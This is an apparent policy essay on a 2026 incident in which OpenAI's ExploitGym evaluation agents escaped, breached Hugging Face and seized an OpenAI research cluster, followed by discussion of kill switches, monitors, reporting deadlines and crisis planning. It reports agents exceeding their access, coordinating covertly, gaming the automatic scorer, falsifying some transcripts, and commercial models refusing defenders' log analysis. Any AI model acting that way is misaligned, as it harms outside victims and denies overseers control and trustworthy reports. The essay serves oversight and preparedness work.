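Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, responders had the evidence but judged it harmless. On 5 July, they recognised a serious security problem and fixed the server, but they treated the problem as a software fault and nobody addressed the agents' search for a way out.

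### Who noticed the break-in

Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the blogger skybrian quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour. By the company's account, the agents spent about two and a half days of that period inside its infrastructure.

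Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped connect several signals that might have looked minor separately. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

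Its defenders' actions may not be the only reason the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could not determine why so many ended then.

Hugging Face also tried to analyse the attackers' logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company ran an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours work that would normally have taken days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. Officials planning a shutdown should do the same, since an order withdrawing several commercial models at once could leave people responding to an attack without the tools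 they need.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

### What OpenAI stopped, and when

Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. At 12:03 on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials. Agents then read 956 stored secrets and took control of a research cluster before responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

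The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and said so publicly on 21 July.

Containment continued for days after the first shutdowns. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down what it believed was every job using the family of research models mainly responsible, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Four days later it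 found another version still running and shut it down.

OpenAI notified the owners of other affected services as it identified them. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations.

### Where the time went

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see agents on the internet, about 26 May | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | About 54 days |
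| Responders let the run continue, 27 June | Agents take the first secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Evaluations resume, 7 July | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | About a day at most |
| Agents take the first secrets, 11 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
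| OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known version, 29 July | 10 days |

A faster switch on 19 July would have reduced the damage to OpenAI's own cluster but would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack there had ended six days earlier. A government order would also have come too late. Law enforcement had Hugging Face's report by 16 July, but nobody could yet say which company's agents to stop.

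OpenAI lost the most valuable time when it classified the June alert and when it decided to restart in July. A company rule could have improved both decisions. It might require engineers to stop a run if an agent obtains internet access or administrator rights that nobody gave it, and require someone outside the evaluation team to approve the restart. Under such a rule, the evaluations would have stopped by 27 June, and a new server patch would not have been enough to resume them on 7 July. The rule would be a full backstop, with a trigger, a stop and a condition for lifting the stop, although no official would be involved.

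The need to pause is easier to see in hindsight, because ExploitGym asks models to attack software and suspicious activity during a run is normal. A rule that stopped every odd run might make cyber testing impossible. But pausing one internal test costs much less than withdrawing a product. Suppose a pause costs $1 million in delayed research, an escape would cost $100 million, and the pause would avert half of that loss. Under the halting rule, engineers should pause whenever the chance of an escape is above 2%. Unauthorised administrator access would surely have met that standard.

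The four-day delay after Hugging Face's announcement was different, because each company held part of the evidence and they had no routine way to compare it. If AI developers had been expected to check their own logs whenever someone reported an attack by unidentified agents, OpenAI might have made the connection on 17 July, before the agents took over its research cluster.

### How severe was it?

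Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and her co-authors offer a scale for loss of control in their Loss of Control Playbook. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) place events on two axes, severity and persistence, where persistence means how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
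- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The July break-in probably counts as a deviation, since Hugging Face recovered and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The scale is useful for comparing incidents afterwards, and it may keep people from treating every malfunction as the start of a catastrophe. It is less useful to an engineer on duty, who does not yet know how the incident will end. On 27 June nobody had been harmed, so a rating based on harm would have supported the decision to carry on.

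OpenAI's new response plan bases an incident's severity on the AI's behaviour. The company is writing triggers for attempts to get around restrictions, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing other companies' security. Its staff had seen the first two behaviours by the end of May.

### OpenAI's 30-minute check

OpenAI now also runs monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts go, at any hour, to someone on duty who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

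This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. It is probably the most important change in the plan. OpenAI is also building a system that would automatically end an evaluation if the people it alerted did not respond quickly. That would cover nights and weekends while leaving the decision to a person whenever one is available.

Full automation is still only a goal. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that the 30 minutes covers only checking the alert, and that OpenAI has not given a total time from first alert to stopped agent. If notification and checking each took the full 30 minutes, an agent would have an hour. At the average rate of the July attack, it could take about 160 actions in that hour, compared with about 900 in the five and a half hours that OpenAI took on 19 July.

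OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. OpenAI also used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring techniques, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. It has not said how often they raise false alarms, which will determine whether tired staff still take the alerts seriously after six months.

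### Who investigates

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

Their review also complicated the explanation in OpenAI's first announcement, that the agents were seeking the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks and believed the scorer would reject the answers they had already obtained by cheating. OpenAI's later figures fit this account. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message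 board. A company that believed the first explanation might just hide the answers better, but under METR's explanation it would make more sense to remove broken tasks or give agents an acceptable way to give up.

Investigators also cannot assume that an AI system's record of its own actions is accurate. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements could both be true if those logs are separate from the altered records, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to verify it.

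METR describes other limits of the review. The reviewers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says any redactions important to the conclusions are noted in the report. METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment. It says, however, that its wish to keep companies cooperating influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. CalMatters reports that a METR staff member made a similar point to the California Senate, saying auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

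The largest gap is that OpenAI's own handling of the incident was outside METR's scope, so the account of the warnings OpenAI missed in June and July comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it, but an independent investigator with a legal right to the records could have asked who knew what on 27 June and why the evaluations resumed so quickly. In many countries, a public body investigates serious aviation accidents and the airline supplies evidence. According to The Decoder, METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

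Public authorities have had a harder time getting answers. A group of 31 members of Congress sent OpenAI more than 23 questions on 10 August and asked for a reply by 24 August. OpenAI replied nine days late, and Rep. Greg Casar called the company's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning". In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but usually far too slowly to influence a decision about restarting.

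### Other stops in 2026

The restart on 7 July was a mistake, and OpenAI has been more cautious since. At the end of August, ExploitGym was still disabled and the main research model still locked away. Other work may resume only case by case, in a restricted environment with monitoring and review.

In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its frontier models for release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It made these decisions itself after the July incident, while preparing for the capabilities of its next model, Astra.

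The September pause began after the configuration error that let a research model reach an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. This is a better basis for a restart than the one in July because it corrects the particular error and also removes a route that any future flaw might open. However, OpenAI itself still judges whether this is enough.

Anthropic, too, decided for itself when it halted external cyber evaluations that summer, after the incidents in its own tests.

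The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, which lasted about 18 days, was the exception because it began with the Commerce Department's export order. Outsiders can at least compare OpenAI's restarts with the problems the company described, but they had no published standard for judging whether the June suspension was justified or lasted long enough.

These cases suggest that developers will stop their own systems when an incident is embarrassing enough, even without a law. They are less reassuring about restarts, because the people who decide whether a model is safe to run again usually work for the company that is losing money while it is off. Requiring an outside reviewer to approve a restart after a serious escape would correct for this conflict of interest without delaying the shutdown.

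### How soon must a company tell the government?

Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The November recommendations would shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours.

The last column of this table shows when a report would have been due if the deadline had been counted from 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident.

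| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status | Due, counting from 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 53, imminent danger to life | Developer | 24 hours | In force | 6 July |
| California recommendation | Developer | 48 hours | Proposed | 7 July |
| FRONTIER Act, referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed auditor | 72 hours | Pending | 8 July |
| Senate Bill 53, other critical incidents | Developer | 15 days | In force | 20 July |
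| AI Kill Switch Act | Company | 15 days | Pending | 20 July |

A 15-day reporting deadline would have expired a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on the day OpenAI restarted the evaluations, four days before the agents took anything from Hugging Face. Officials who received a report within 48 hours might still have done nothing, but they could have asked why agents had taken over a server and what would prevent them from doing it again.

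The definition of a reportable incident may matter more than the deadline. Under Senate Bill 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the July break-in did not. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but a company could dispute whether that provision applied. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers loss of control without mentioning injury, according to Lori Trahan's office, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The office's summary gives no deadline for developers' own reports, because the 72-hour deadline applies only to auditors' referrals.

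Shorter deadlines have drawbacks. A report written after two days will contain mistakes, and a company that fears liability may avoid investigating so that it has less to report. Lawmakers could ask for a brief first notice within 48 hours and a full report two weeks later, and start the clock when staff first have reason to suspect an escape. They could also protect companies from penalties for honest errors in the first notice. But none of these deadlines replaces a duty to warn potential victims directly, who are often the people outside the company who most need to know.

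### Planning for emergencies nobody can predict

Preparedness researchers want companies and governments to do much of this work beforehand. Stix and colleagues focus on what an operator can control without knowing exactly what a model can do. They recommend examining where an AI system will operate, which tools it can reach and what it is allowed to do with them, then giving it only the access its task requires. Broader access caused a problem in OpenAI's research environment, where many separate jobs used the same credential for the package server and the agents exploited it to gain administrator rights. OpenAI has since removed shared credentials from this kind of work.

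Stix and colleagues also call for emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into action, because they expect some danger to remain even if researchers learn to give AI systems the right goals. A system with the right goals can still malfunction, and people will keep giving AI more access because it is useful. Stix and colleagues therefore think society will probably reach a state in which a single fault could lead to loss of control, and will have to stay prepared for as long as that state lasts. The argument is theoretical, and they give no probabilities, but it explains why a backstop could be worth maintaining permanently, instead of just until researchers solve the problem of AI's goals.

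Governments face a wider range of possible emergencies and cannot write a separate plan for each. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from what a government must be able to do. Britain's pandemic planning shows the danger of starting from a forecast instead. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

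Their method has three stages:

1. Planners collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. They look for variety, not likelihood.
2. They list capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, they ask whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also rate how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.
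3. They apply a decision rule. A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might pay only for protection against the worst cases.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis by themselves, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%, the highest share. The capabilities needed only in the very worst scenarios were all forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, deployments and infrastructure, and together they look much like a narrow backstop.

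The pilot also suggests that loss of control leaves unusually little room for error. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would get all 12 right only 28% of the time. At 99% each, it would succeed 89% of the time. Biological scenarios needed far fewer capabilities, and for some of them a government could draw on institutions it already has.

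These results are weak evidence because the research team did the rating itself, with at most two people rating each capability. Mengesha and colleagues say they hold the rankings lightly. The questions are still useful. For example, the researchers ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, which agency would be in charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need. A government that cannot answer these questions today has found a gap in its preparations, and it can do this without estimating any probabilities.

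### What drills can test

A plan may also fail because nobody has practised it. The need to work out who was behind an attack stood out in RAND's exercise, and it also delayed Hugging Face and OpenAI in July.

Drills help only if someone acts on the results. In October 2016 Britain rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that its plans and capabilities were not sufficient. Many of the weaknesses remained when COVID-19 arrived. Britain now assesses all 23 of its national response capabilities, and in 2026, for the first time, it had people look for flaws in that assessment.

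Goryachev suggests that companies measure the minutes between an alert and a stopped agent in a real test, and record who may stop an agent outside working hours and when that person last tried it. These are good measures of containment, but in July the harder problem was deciding which runs to stop. A better drill would give engineers the evidence that OpenAI had on 27 June, mixed with alerts from harmless runs, and ask them which runs they would stop. The company could then count the dangerous runs they missed and the harmless ones they interrupted.

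### A channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. An escaped agent could easily break into systems in another country, where officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack by a foreign government. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. A Chinese bank or power company in the same position might suspect the American military, and its government might retaliate before an American developer had noticed anything wrong.

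The channel can prevent this only if each side has someone on duty who can ask the other whether it recognises an attack and can get a quick answer from companies at home. Whoever replies should also be able to share technical details that help the victim stop the agents, since a bare denial would be hard to believe. Both governments may hesitate to share these details because they could reveal what their best models can do or how their defences work.

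The channel also depends on domestic reporting. Between 16 and 20 July, American officials could not have told China that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because OpenAI did not know. Faster detection would have helped most, followed by a rule requiring companies to report a suspected escape within a day or two. Under a 15-day deadline, a government could still be denying responsibility in good faith two weeks after one of its companies found the cause.
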